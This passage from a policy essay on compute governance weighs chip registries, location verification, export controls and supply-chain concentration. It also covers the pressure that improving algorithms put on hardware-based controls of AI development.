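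Some proposals would deliberately keep the supply chain concentrated. The MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking machines would make it harder for more countries to build advanced chip factories. The paper on hardware-enabled guarantees suggests tracking some of those machines as well as the chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls can keep computing power in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to join an agreement. Such policies conflict with the work of competition authorities, which have been looking for ways to bring more suppliers into these markets. The policies would also keep prices higher for customers by protecting companies like NVIDIA and TSMC from competitors.

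China is already building its own supply chain. CSET finds that Chinese toolmakers are steadily gaining market share, though they remain weak in lithography, which prints circuits onto chips. Export controls give Chinese customers a strong reason to buy domestic tools. An American registry can't count Huawei's chips, and NVIDIA can't block their sale. Supply concentration outside China can therefore slow Chinese AI developers, but other governments would need an agreement with China to see what its factories make.

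#### Nobody has counted the chips already sold

Barnett thinks new production is much easier to track than chips already sold. Developers are increasingly able to combine different kinds of hardware, so a secret project could add old, unregistered GPUs to new ones.

One reply is that old chips gradually matter less. If the world's computing power doubled every year and governments registered everything new, unregistered chips would account for only an eighth of the total after three years. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a group that wants to train a dangerous model needs a certain number of chips, not a certain share of the world's supply. But old chips also break and use more electricity for the same work. Large cloud companies could register theirs from existing records, though chips that have already been smuggled would mostly stay unregistered.

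#### Tracking has security and commercial costs

NVIDIA has long held that its GPUs should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of its chips, and customers elsewhere might also choose a competitor if they thought an American company or agency could monitor or disable their hardware. Transformer notes that this could help Huawei.

Measuring location by delay requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and it doesn't reveal the data on the chip. *The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, goes further and says the act forbids such features. However, the passage it quotes says only that the act may not be read as requiring them. Customers may also worry about future requirements. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a bill that would require each advanced processor to verify a license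 before it connects.

For companies that sell servers, the more immediate problem is delay. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of the server maker International Computer Concepts complains that honest customers in Malaysia now face another layer of checks after passing the earlier ones. But he would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. NVIDIA's decision to make the tool mandatory suggests that it, too, now prefers tracking to losing access to these markets.

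Sastry and colleagues warn that the registry would itself be a security risk, because a detailed record of who has how much computing power would attract spies and competitors. They recommend leaving out small users and chips not meant for AI, which would also protect individuals' privacy.

#### Concentration gives a few companies power

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among AI companies. It explains that a company whose customers depend on it for something scarce can set the terms of access and decide who enters the market. Compute governance uses this power for public purposes, but relying on the company can also make it more important. If BIS relies on NVIDIA to track chips and refuse suspicious buyers, the government will find it harder to act against NVIDIA.

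NVIDIA also has a large financial interest in the rules. At the December 2026 Senate hearing, Senator Jim Banks said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his GAIN AI Act, Eastland reported. Governments could reduce the conflict of interest by running the landmark servers themselves and using independent auditors. That would give governments more power, and Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the main risks of compute governance. An oppressive government could use the same registry to cut off a company it disliked, so they recommend legal safeguards and regular reviews of what the controls cover.

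#### Better algorithms need less computing power

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 50,000 GPUs to train today would take about 1,850 after three years, which is 26 racks. At the fastest rate, it would take about 830 after one year.

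A registry accurate enough to catch a secret project with 50,000 GPUs in 2026 would have to become more accurate every year to catch an equally capable one later. Barnett expects that if algorithms keep improving, governing AI through computing power will probably become infeasible eventually, for example if a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that AI has outgrown a hardware-based approach. That goes too far, since customers have reserved nearly all of the main ODMs' new AI server capacity through 2027, which they would be unlikely to do if hardware no longer limited them. Better algorithms help companies with a million GPUs as well as those with a thousand, so the most advanced models will probably still come from companies that a registry could easily identify.

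Older abilities that remain dangerous are the harder problem. A model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous after better models appear, and each year more groups can afford to train one with the same ability. Barnett therefore argues that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would also have to restrict some research. Concentrated hardware production offers little help with that, because testing a new idea takes far fewer chips than training a leading model.
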